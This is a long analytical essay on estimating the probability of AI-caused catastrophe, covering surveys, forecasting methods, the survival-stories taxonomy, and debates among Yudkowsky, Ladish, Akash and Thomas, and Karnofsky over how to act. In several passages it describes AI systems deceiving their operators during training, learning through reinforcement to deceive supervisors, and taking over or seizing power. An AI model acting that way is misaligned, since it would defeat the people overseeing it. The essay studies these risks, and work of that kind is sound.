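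Who answered also affects how far to trust the forecasts. Most people at the summit had already chosen to devote their careers to these risks, although their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that interviewed Irving, found people through its own contacts and does not claim they are representative.

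A self-selected group's forecasts can differ widely from those of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard talk on AI existential risk put that risk at 50.5% on average before the talk began. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

### How people arrive at the numbers

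Most of these figures are answers to a question, with no calculation behind them. Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Answers of this kind can change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. The date for a 50% chance was 2098 when it asked about automating every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the form of the question.

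The Forecasting Research Institute uses a newer method, taking the median of four AI models' forecasts. For 2050, those forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but success on already resolved questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast a catastrophe decades away. The models were presumably also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their forecasts are not a fully independent check on human opinion.

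Other forecasters split the question into stages and multiply the probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave each stage a wide range of probabilities and reached a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that averages mislead here, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. For decisions, though, the average matters. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 1% and gives a 10% chance that it is 50%. They think the risk is very probably below 3%, but their overall credence in catastrophe should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

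### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists the ways humanity could survive AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false, and each could be false in two main ways.

| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
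| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | First | Progress has been fast, and talent and money keep flowing in |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | First | The whole world must agree, although each country or company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Second | Scarce resources and human attempts to control AI create conflicts |
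| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | More powerful systems require ever more reliable safeguards |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To calculate the chance of that, a forecaster estimates how likely each story is, assuming that the ones before it have failed. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters puts most faith in alignment. She gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. Her chance of doom is therefore

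0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

Moderate disagreements about each story produce enormous disagreements about the overall chance of doom. A forecaster who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance of doom. One who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and one who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The last two forecasters differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on doom.

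Cappelen and colleagues think the 1 in 10,000 figure is unreasonable, and the need for conditional estimates supports their view. If humanity fails to ban dangerous research because companies and countries are racing, the same race may leave little time for alignment or oversight. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance in the remaining cases to keep the chance of doom below 5%.

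Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion that the risk is at least 5% is less secure because, as they acknowledge, there may be other survival stories. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance would halve any of the totals, reducing the 6.25% to about 3.1%. The totals are also hard to compare with Hubinger's figure, because the paper covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom.

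The taxonomy is more helpful for comparing actions. For the forecaster who favours alignment, raising its chance from 50% to 60% would cut the chance of doom from 21.6% to about 17.3%, while raising the chance of a technical plateau from 10% to 20% would cut it only to 19.2%. If ten percentage points are equally easy to gain in every story, adding them to the story that is already most likely reduces the chance of doom most.

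### The case against relying on these figures

The most detailed criticism comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is to count similar events in the past, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to losing control of superintelligent AI. Past deaths from AI are no substitute because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, they involve current technology, while people are worried about future technology.

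A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate how often larger ones occur because the relationship between size and frequency is regular. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that, with enough data on asteroids, people will reach the same answer whatever they believed at first. Nobody has comparable data or theory for AI, so people who start with different assumptions about it can keep disagreeing.

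That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

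Bias could therefore go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to enter AI safety or take up forecasting, and that a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment in some circles. They also think that putting numbers on vague fears gives them undeserved authority. When they reposted the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they made clear that they object only to quantifying this risk. Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

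In the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. Harford adds that forecasters can get a number right and still miss the important question. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops.

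The argument about records is strongest for small probabilities. It explains why we can't easily tell a forecaster who is right to say 1% from one who should have said 0.01%. It is a much weaker defense of someone who says that doom is more than 50% likely within ten years. Such a person should usually expect some warning signs that others don't, and can state them in advance.

### Why decisions still need an estimate

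Governments and individuals have to act whether or not anyone can justify a probability for a catastrophe. Someone who spends nothing on preventing one is acting as if it is unlikely or the spending would do little. Stating a probability at least lets others challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts also let people see who is consistently right about AI's progress and can complement scenario planning.

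Forecasts of smaller disasters will provide some of that evidence sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If a forecaster is badly wrong about such an event, we should have less confidence in their account of the danger, although being right would not prove them right about extinction.

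Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for laws, but it doesn't help a researcher or donor decide what to work on or fund.

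A rough estimate of a catastrophe's probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units and a precaution would reduce its probability by a tenth of its current value. If the precaution costs 10 units, it is worthwhile whenever the catastrophe has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 25% should both support it. If the precaution costs 1,000 units, the threshold rises to 10% and only the second person should support it. Better forecasts would help in deciding on the expensive precaution, but would not change the decision on the cheap one unless the risk might be below 0.1%.

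People can also look for measures that do well under many assumptions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers can do more than ask experts for probabilities, and recommends additional tools for handling the uncertainty. Many people already take a position without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

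### Earlier forecasts of nuclear war and famine

Confident forecasts of catastrophe have failed before. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race accelerated and spread to more countries, with no agreement on testing, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. The race continued and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no country used a nuclear weapon in war during that decade. In Snow's defense, his forecast assumed no agreement on testing, and the great powers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963.

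A decade without nuclear war is strong evidence against a forecast that put the risk at 99%, but weak evidence against one that put it at 30%. Suppose someone in 1960 thought the risk of nuclear war over the next decade was equally likely to be 30% or 3%. After ten years without one, they should still have given the 30% figure a 42% chance of being right.

Forecasts of mass starvation did no better. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in countries such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia killed far fewer. *Famine 1975!* (1967), by William and Paul Paddock, argued that India was beyond saving and that the United States should send its food aid elsewhere. Withholding aid from India could have caused some of the deaths the Paddocks expected. India's wheat harvest grew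 from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers adopted the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution.

These famous mistakes do not show how often such forecasts fail. Forecasters have also missed disasters, and some warnings prevent what they predict.

Survivorship bias is strongest for predictions of extinction. Shendruk remarks that religious predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong so far, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one. If 1,000 planets each face a 90% risk of extinction, about 100 will survive, and their historians will all report that every prediction of extinction has failed. Historians on planets that were never in danger will report the same. A record of failed predictions is therefore much weaker evidence about extinction than about disasters that leave survivors. Snow and Ehrlich predicted disasters that many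 people would have survived, so their failed predictions do count against them.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Forecasters sometimes report a model's result as though the model could not be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If physicists argue that the chance of such a disaster is one in a billion, the chance that their argument is wrong may be far larger. The probability of disaster then depends mostly on how likely disaster would be if the argument were wrong.

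Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The same reasoning applies to a very pessimistic model. Suppose a model gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, a forecaster is 80% confident in the model, and she thinks that survival has a 30% chance if the model is wrong. Her overall chance of survival is

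0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.008 + 0.060 = 6.8%.

Almost nine-tenths of this total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If improving the model lowered its estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only to 6.0%. Changing the last number would affect the total far more.

| Chance of survival if the model is wrong | Overall chance of survival |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
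| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 12.8% |
| 90% | 18.8% |

The forecaster cannot get this number from the model, because the number applies only if the model is wrong. She has to use other evidence, such as a rival model or what she believed before she saw this one. Her choice of number also depends on which mistakes in the model she thinks are likely. Yudkowsky, for example, claims that surprises usually make hard problems harder, which would favour a low number.

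When a model gives only a 1% chance of survival, bad surprises can't lower it much further. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, there is an 80% chance that survival is impossible and a 20% chance that it is as likely as not. Survival then has a 10% chance if the model is wrong, and a 2.8% chance overall. The possibility of error nearly triples the model's estimate, even though an error would most likely mean that survival is impossible.

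Doubt about a model affects optimistic forecasts too. Suppose a model gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A forecaster who is 80% confident in the model, and who thinks the chance is 5% if the model is wrong, should give about 1% overall. She should make this adjustment only once, whether it raises or lowers the forecast. Someone who says "90%" may already have lowered a model's 99% to allow for error, and a listener who then lowers the 90% to allow for error would be counting the same doubt twice.

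### The difference between 90% and 99.9%

A 90% chance of doom leaves a 10% chance of survival, and a 99.9% chance leaves 0.1%. For someone trying to raise the chance of survival, the difference matters only to the extent that it affects how much the available actions can raise it.

| Effect of the action | Points added to survival at 90% doom | Points added at 99.9% doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles the odds of survival | 8.2 | 0.1 |
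| Opens a separate route to survival that works 1% of the time | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Has no effect on survival | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the odds of survival helps about 80 times as much in the less pessimistic case. An independent route to survival is worth slightly more in the more pessimistic case, because humanity is less likely to survive without it. People with different estimates of P(doom) may therefore agree that the independent route is worth trying. Two people may also share an estimate of 90% and disagree about everything they could do.

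The level of risk also matters for choices that benefit people only if they survive. Saving for retirement, which Soares has stopped doing, is worth about a hundred times as much with a 10% chance of living to spend the money as with a 0.1% chance. Such choices may reveal what someone believes, but they do little to change the danger.

A single P(doom) also leaves unclear which actions the forecaster has already taken into account. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and everyone was sure engineers would deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the risk was so low. With an asteroid, we can at least ask what would happen if nobody acted. The reader doubted that this question makes sense for AI, because companies already try to make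 their systems controllable so they can sell them.

Conditional forecasts are more useful here. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 if its capabilities improve slowly until 2030, and a 5% chance if they improve rapidly. That suggests slower progress might reduce the risk by up to four percentage points, but it does not show that a policy to slow AI would do so. Slow progress might come from scientific difficulties that also make AI less dangerous, and a policy might fail to slow progress or create dangers of its own.

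## Arguments over how to act when catastrophe is forecast

People who agree that humanity has a 1% chance of survival can still disagree about what to work on, which risks to take and how to stay motivated. The best-known argument over these questions began in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI. Some respondents accept his odds but dispute the attitude he recommends, while others dispute the odds.

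### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" begins with a scenario in which a researcher looks inside an AI system during training and finds signs that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers carry on because nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't, they aren't certain that the signs are real, and rival companies are close behind. Yudkowsky adds that even if two of the leading companies stopped, a third would destroy the world about a year later.

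He therefore thinks we are at the flat bottom of the logistic success curve, where doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Someone who measures their work in percentage points will see no result from anything they do, and may give up.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to redefine success, so that a person should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defines dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. Each bit, or doubling of the odds, earns one dignity point, wherever the odds started. Someone who improves them from a million to one against to 250,000 to one against earns two points and has succeeded, even though the chance of survival has risen by only 0.0003 percentage points.

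Small gains could also matter more than they seem to. Yudkowsky accepts that he may be wrong about something fundamental, and that the mistake may make survival easier. He cannot say where such a surprise would come from, but he thinks people could exploit it only if they had skilled teams and a clear understanding of the problem. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he called such a surprise a "miracle", meaning a helpful failof his model. He wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing the results, because taking advantage of any miracle would plausibly require such a group.

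He also warns readers not to count on a miracle. When an engineer misunderstands rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

The post does not ask people to work as hard as they can. Yudkowsky says that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was roughly even, because effort mattered most then. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), which puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%, similarly advises people to work more when there is a clear route to a better result and to sacrifice less of the present when there isn't. Anyone who eases off on this advice should first be fairly sure that their work can do little, because if the forecast is wrong, they may be easing off when their effort is most valuable.

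### How much of it was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April, and in its last question an imaginary questioner asks whether all of it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. Asked which version to believe, he tells the questioner to work out what is true. The post drew more than 500 comments, and some readers remained unsure what MIRI had announced.

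The argument itself was almost certainly serious. In a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a colleague at MIRI wrote that as far as he knew, only the title and the final answer were jokes. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, points out that Yudkowsky often talked about dying with dignity in MIRI's late-2021 conversations.

The title was misleading about MIRI, though. The colleague explained that the institute had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five of them had answered his survey about a year earlier and put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five gave humanity at least a 30% chance. MIRI did change direction later, and said in a 2024 update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

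### What dignity measures

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways to keep working towards a goal that seems out of reach. People can change their psychology so that bad odds no longer discourage them, but few manage it. They can change their beliefs and decide that something they do will make survival likely. Or they can change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposes.

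Changing a belief does more damage than changing a goal because beliefs depend on one another. A researcher who persuades herself that her method will probably work has to explain away the evidence against it. She may then misjudge how AI systems behave, how good her critics are and how much time is left. She could change her goal without altering her forecasts.

A plan's dignity may also be easier to judge than its effect on the chance of survival. When every plan seems to leave that chance at 0%, people can often still tell which one is more careful and serious. One reader compared this to tidying a computer program without knowing where the bugs are. The programmer can't say which bug the tidying will expose, but has good reason to expect it to help.

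But the word "dignity" can also lead people to judge a plan by how it looks. The post gives credit for a heroic attempt to detect danger that could never have worked because the newest AI systems stored their data in a slightly different format. Under the technical definition, that attempt earns no dignity unless it raised the odds.

The critic TurnTrout makes this complaint with the example of his mother locked in a vault. He says that searching for dignified plans is different from searching for plans that get her out. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) replies that the two searches differ only for someone who is bad at making dignified plans. When its writer's wife had cancer, the wish not to regret leaving something untried was a good reason to try whatever might help. That wish works well as long as a person keeps asking whether each plan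 might help. Otherwise, TurnTrout is right that a substitute goal can draw effort away from the real one.

### Convenient assumptions

When the odds are bad, people are also tempted to plan for a different world. Suppose a planner's scheme can work only if some unlikely claim is true, and critics give her good reasons to think it is false. She keeps the claim as a convenient assumption, replying that if the critics are right, everyone is doomed anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong.

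Yudkowsky objects that people who make one improbable assumption rarely stop there, because they can respond to each new piece of bad news by making another. A planner might assume that AI progress will slow down, that a simple training method will make AI systems safe, and that every company will adopt it. If each claim has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, all three hold only 0.8% of the time. Her plan may be excellent in those cases and useless in the rest. Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once, and that people who reason this way seldom count their assumptions.

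Such schemes also take money and staff away from work on the world as it appears to be. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on their actual situation and were ready for a surprise that nobody had chosen in advance. People can also use "we're doomed anyway" to answer any objection to a scheme, even that it would make things worse.

The danger shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if an assumption holds and lowers it by 2 points if it doesn't. If the planner's credence in the assumption is 5%, the net effect is

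0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 = 1.0 − 1.9 = −0.9 points.

A planner who adopts the assumption counts only the 20-point gain and ignores the harm the plan could do if the assumption is false. The plan breaks even when the assumption has about a 9% chance of being true. If the chance is 5%, the plan is worth trying only if the possible harm is below about 1.05 points.

The same calculation is awkward for Yudkowsky, because a plan cannot lower the chance of survival by two percentage points if that chance is already below 2%. If humanity otherwise had a 0.1% chance, the worst the plan could do is reduce it to zero, and its net effect would be 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 0.1, or about +0.9 percentage points. The argument that "we're doomed anyway" therefore gets stronger as the chance of survival without the plan gets smaller.

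Yudkowsky has two good answers. The first is that the planner's numbers are probably far too high. He claims that in a field as difficult as AI safety, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has almost none, and one that seems certain to work may have only a 50% chance. If the true credence in the assumption is 0.5%, and the plan would add only 2 points if the assumption held, then the plan gains 0.01 points on average and risks about 0.1. He cites no record of past plans to support such steep discounts, and the experts who forecast COVID-19 vaccines were too pessimistic. But people attached to a plan are poor judges of its chances.

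He also answers that the planner may have more to lose than she thinks, because her forecast may be wrong. A forecaster whose model gave survival a 1% chance could estimate the overall chance at 6.8% after allowing for model error. A reckless plan could eliminate most of that chance.

### Working on the cases where effort matters

A planner can design her work for unlikely cases without believing that they are likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity will fail whatever she does, a 5% chance that it will survive whatever she does, and a 5% chance that the result depends on work like hers. A project that raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in the last case, and changes nothing in the other two, raises it by half a percentage point overall. Redesigning the project for the 90% case would make no sense, because she can't affect the result there.

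She still has to include the other cases in the calculation. If the project also cut the chance of survival from 100% to 90% in the cases where humanity would otherwise be safe, it would lose exactly as much as it gained, and a planner who ignored those cases would not notice. She would also mislead her colleagues if she described humanity's prospects as they look in the favourable 5% of cases.

Ladish makes a related distinction between comfortable improbabilities and things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, so people can reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will. For example, survival might require both a method for making AI systems safe and an agreement among companies to use it. A researcher can develop the method even if she thinks an agreement is unlikely. She would be making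 a mistake if she assumed the agreement would happen and therefore chose a method that does harm without it, or turned down a chance to help bring it about.

### Playing to outs

Ladish, who later founded Palisade Research, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument but finds his name for it depressing. He notes that an internet search for "dying with dignity" mostly finds pages about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. His alternative, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which draws could still win the game and prepares for one of them, however unlikely. She may be tempted to limit her losses instead, but that usually just makes the defeat slower.

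Suppose a card player has one turn left and 40 cards in her deck, two of which could save her from defeat. She can use her last resources to make the defeat look closer, or keep them so that she can play one of those two cards if she draws it. Since a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one, she should keep them, even though she has only a 5% chance of drawing one of the two cards.

A player can know that she will probably lose and still look for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish thinks this kind of hope is compatible with an honest view of the odds. He suggests that people who have no outs look for some, such as new research strategies, exceptional researchers, and policies that would give people more time.

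*A collection of approaches to confronting doom* suggests that the change of name may not make much difference. Few people can believe that they will almost certainly lose and still find winning a motivating goal. The rest may instead aim to play as well as possible, which is much the same as aiming for dignity points. The post also raises the concern that looking for outs pushes people towards complete plans. A Magic player might stake the game on a 10% chance followed by an independent 30% chance, which gives her a 3% chance of winning. Nobody can map out a route to safe AI so precisely. Better tools for understanding AI systems, or conversations with governments, may be worthwhile even though neither is a complete plan.

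### Outs that nobody has noticed

A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Several readers thought this was the main danger in Ladish's advice, because someone who plays to the outs they can see may destroy others they can't see.

Suppose an activist sees one route to survival with a 1% chance of success and overlooks several others that add up to 4%. He finds a drastic action that would double the chance of the route he sees but halve the chance of the rest. He believes he is raising humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2%, but he is lowering it from 5% to 4%. He can make this mistake just by failing to ask whether anyone else has a better idea, or might have one later. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* repeats a similar warning from Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, that it is dangerous to believe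 you have only one option.

Violent plans are the extreme case. Ladish answers that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to outs does not justify carrying out a bad plan. A commenter on his post added that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at executing them, and cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Even so, the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

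Another participant pointed out that it is much easier to do great damage than to solve the problem. If 99 people respond to Ladish's advice with work that adds 0.001 points each, and one responds with an act that subtracts 0.2 points, the net result is a loss of about 0.1 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one harmful response can outweigh many sensible ones. Even well-meaning people may work against each other. One might be trying to persuade AI companies to share their safety research while another is trying to turn the public against them.

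Yudkowsky deals with reckless acts by making ethics part of dignity. He argues that people who justify such acts by their consequences usually leave out most of the consequences. Someone who wants to rob a bank and give the money to the poor may count the people fed but forget the chance of getting caught, the loss of trust and the effects of others copying them. He says people who don't think of these things unprompted should rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

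He applies the same reasoning to deception, such as telling the public that everything is fine to prevent panic or attract money. If good people lie, others have no reason to believe them when an opportunity appears that requires everyone to cooperate. He also advises against wailing about doom in the streets, because that would associate an accurate belief with people who can't control themselves.

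Yudkowsky describes himself as relatively safe to be around because he would not give up his ethics for a doomed plan, and he expects all such plans to fail. This reasoning restrains only people who doubt their own plans. A reckless person is convinced that his plan is the exception. A flat rule against violence and deception is safer because it applies even when he feels sure.

### Reasoning back from imagined successes

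Ladish tells people to look for outs but says little about how to find them. Later in 2022, Akash and Thomas described an exercise for doing so in *Possible miracles*. They had spent many hours studying how efforts to make AI safe could fail, and decided to try imagining success instead. In the exercise, a person imagines that humanity has succeeded and asks how and why it won and what that world looked like. The person then works backwards to projects that would make such a success more likely, or that would help people notice the opportunity in time.

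The exercise produced 19 possible routes, including these four:

| Imagined reason for success | Why it seemed possible in 2022 | A project it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A newcomer finds an approach that everyone else missed | Fewer than 300 people worked on the problem | Look for talent outside the United States and Britain |
| Ordinary bright people do well with good teaching | More researchers were becoming ready to train others | Expand mentorship, including for people from other disciplines |
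| Leaders of AI companies take the danger more seriously | The case for concern had no short and rigorous introduction | Write one, and organise better meetings with the companies |
| Companies learn what precautions to take | Many leaders wanted to be safe but did not know how | Design tests that a system must pass before release |

Some of the other routes are largely outside anyone's control. For instance, computer chips might improve more slowly, or AI systems might become easier to understand as they approach human ability because they start to use human concepts. The useful work in these cases is preparing to notice such an opening and use it if it comes.

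Akash, who wrote most of the post, has doubts about the word "miracle" because it implies a chance of success below 1% and encourages people to wait and hope rather than make something happen.

The exercise is better for finding projects than for choosing between them. Someone imagining a success can pick everything that goes right, so a vivid story isn't evidence that the success is likely. Several of the 19 routes also depend on the same facts about how AI systems learn, so their chances of success are not independent. A route can also be dangerous. One involves copying safety researchers' brains into computers, where they could work a thousand times faster, but Akash and Thomas point out that these researchers might seize power or accidentally build the kind of AI they were trying to prevent.

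In *Every point of intervention*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) argues for varied interventions instead of reliance on one plan. For example, if a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a 90% chance, it has about a 66% chance of happening. Reducing each step's chance to 80% cuts this to about 41%, even though no single intervention comes close to solving the problem. If the steps are correlated, reducing the source of the correlation may also be worthwhile. Competition between AI companies, for instance, might make all four steps more likely, in which case easing it would help with all of them.

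### "Success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputes that humanity has almost no chance of avoiding an AI takeover. In his 2023 essay "Success without dignity", he puts the chance above 10% even in a "minimal-dignity" future, where the groups focused on the danger hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. He does not want anyone to relax, because he thinks the outcome is still open and that extra work is most valuable in such cases.

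The first of two problems Karnofsky identifies is building AI systems that are both safe and roughly as capable as humans. He thinks this could be easy. A system that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may already understand the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and a little more training might be enough to make it do so. Companies could also train some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, or search hard for situations where a system misbehaves and train it not to.

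People must then stop anyone from releasing a more dangerous system. Safe AI systems could help by doing safety research, monitoring other systems and repairing security flaws. Karnofsky thinks safe systems might greatly outnumber dangerous ones and that this advantage could grow.

Part of his case is out of date. He was encouraged that the best models of the time learned mainly by predicting text, with only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, and the system may learn to get those rewards by deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and companies have since used much more reinforcement learning.

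He considers three common reasons for expecting doom. AI systems may become far more capable than people before anyone has built safe human-level ones, human-level ability may bring dangerous ambitions, or a few dangerous systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even when safe ones outnumber them. He thinks each reason is plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Together they could still make doom more likely than not. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one were enough to doom humanity, the chance of doom would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That is consistent with his claim that humanity has a more than 10% chance of survival.

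Karnofsky also argues that most successful undertakings look like a mess up close, and that a bednet with holes may still prevent malaria. His examples are the eradication of smallpox, the progress of solar power and the absence of nuclear explosions since 1945 except in tests. The smallpox campaign fits well, but the campaign against malaria was also a mess and failed.

The smallpox campaign also had time to correct its mistakes, and much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky is about whether people will have that time with AI. Yudkowsky expects that people will meet the most dangerous conditions before they can test for them properly. Karnofsky expects a period with human-level systems, perhaps only months long, in which people and safe AI systems can find and fix problems. Ordinary competence could help a great deal if Karnofsky is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, most ordinary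 precautions will fail the first time they are needed.

### How the four approaches differ

| Approach | Chance of survival | Recommended work | Tolerance of risk | Effect on morale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | Close to zero | Face the hardest problems and build skills that could exploit a surprise | Low, with no lying and no betting everything on one assumption | Makes small gains feel worthwhile, but sounds to some like giving up |
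| Ladish | Very low, for the sake of argument | Find real outs and prepare to use them | Low in intention, though some readers may hear a call to gamble | Keeps attention on winning |
| Akash and Thomas | No figure | Projects that make an imagined success likelier or easier to notice | Mixed, since the list includes some dangerous routes | Produces concrete ideas, but "miracle" may encourage waiting |
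| Karnofsky | Above 10%, even with minimal dignity | Many ordinary improvements, including standards, security and communication | Moderate, accepting some work that could backfire | Makes every bit of progress count |

The same project can appeal to all four views. For example, building a team that is very good at running experiments on AI systems would earn dignity points, keep an out open, help to exploit a miracle, and count as an ordinary improvement.

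They differ more over modest projects. Suppose ten improvements each raise the odds of survival by a fifth. Together they multiply the odds by about 6.2, which raises a 10% chance of survival to about 41% but a 0.1% chance to only about 0.6%. Someone who believes the lower figure will naturally look for something that could multiply the odds by hundreds, such as a brilliant new idea or more time to find one.

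Karnofsky suspects that this conclusion suits people who would rather do intellectual work than deal with reputations and regulators. But someone who enjoys building institutions has a similar motive for believing that institutions will be enough, and neither motive is evidence about the odds.

Karnofsky also thinks it may sometimes be right to accept more awkward trade-offs, such as joining an AI company even if that speeds up AI, or doing something that makes frank discussion harder. Yudkowsky puts honesty first because he expects any unforeseen opportunity to depend on people who can trust one another.

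### Staying motivated without changing the forecast

Evidence about which attitude keeps people working is mostly anecdotal, and nobody has tested dignity points against outs. One reader said that Yudkowsky's post had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem, since they could no longer assume that the experts would. In a comment on his own post, Ladish mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. The experiment in which managers of simulated companies often abandoned very hard goals gives some reason to prefer a goal that rewards partial progress.

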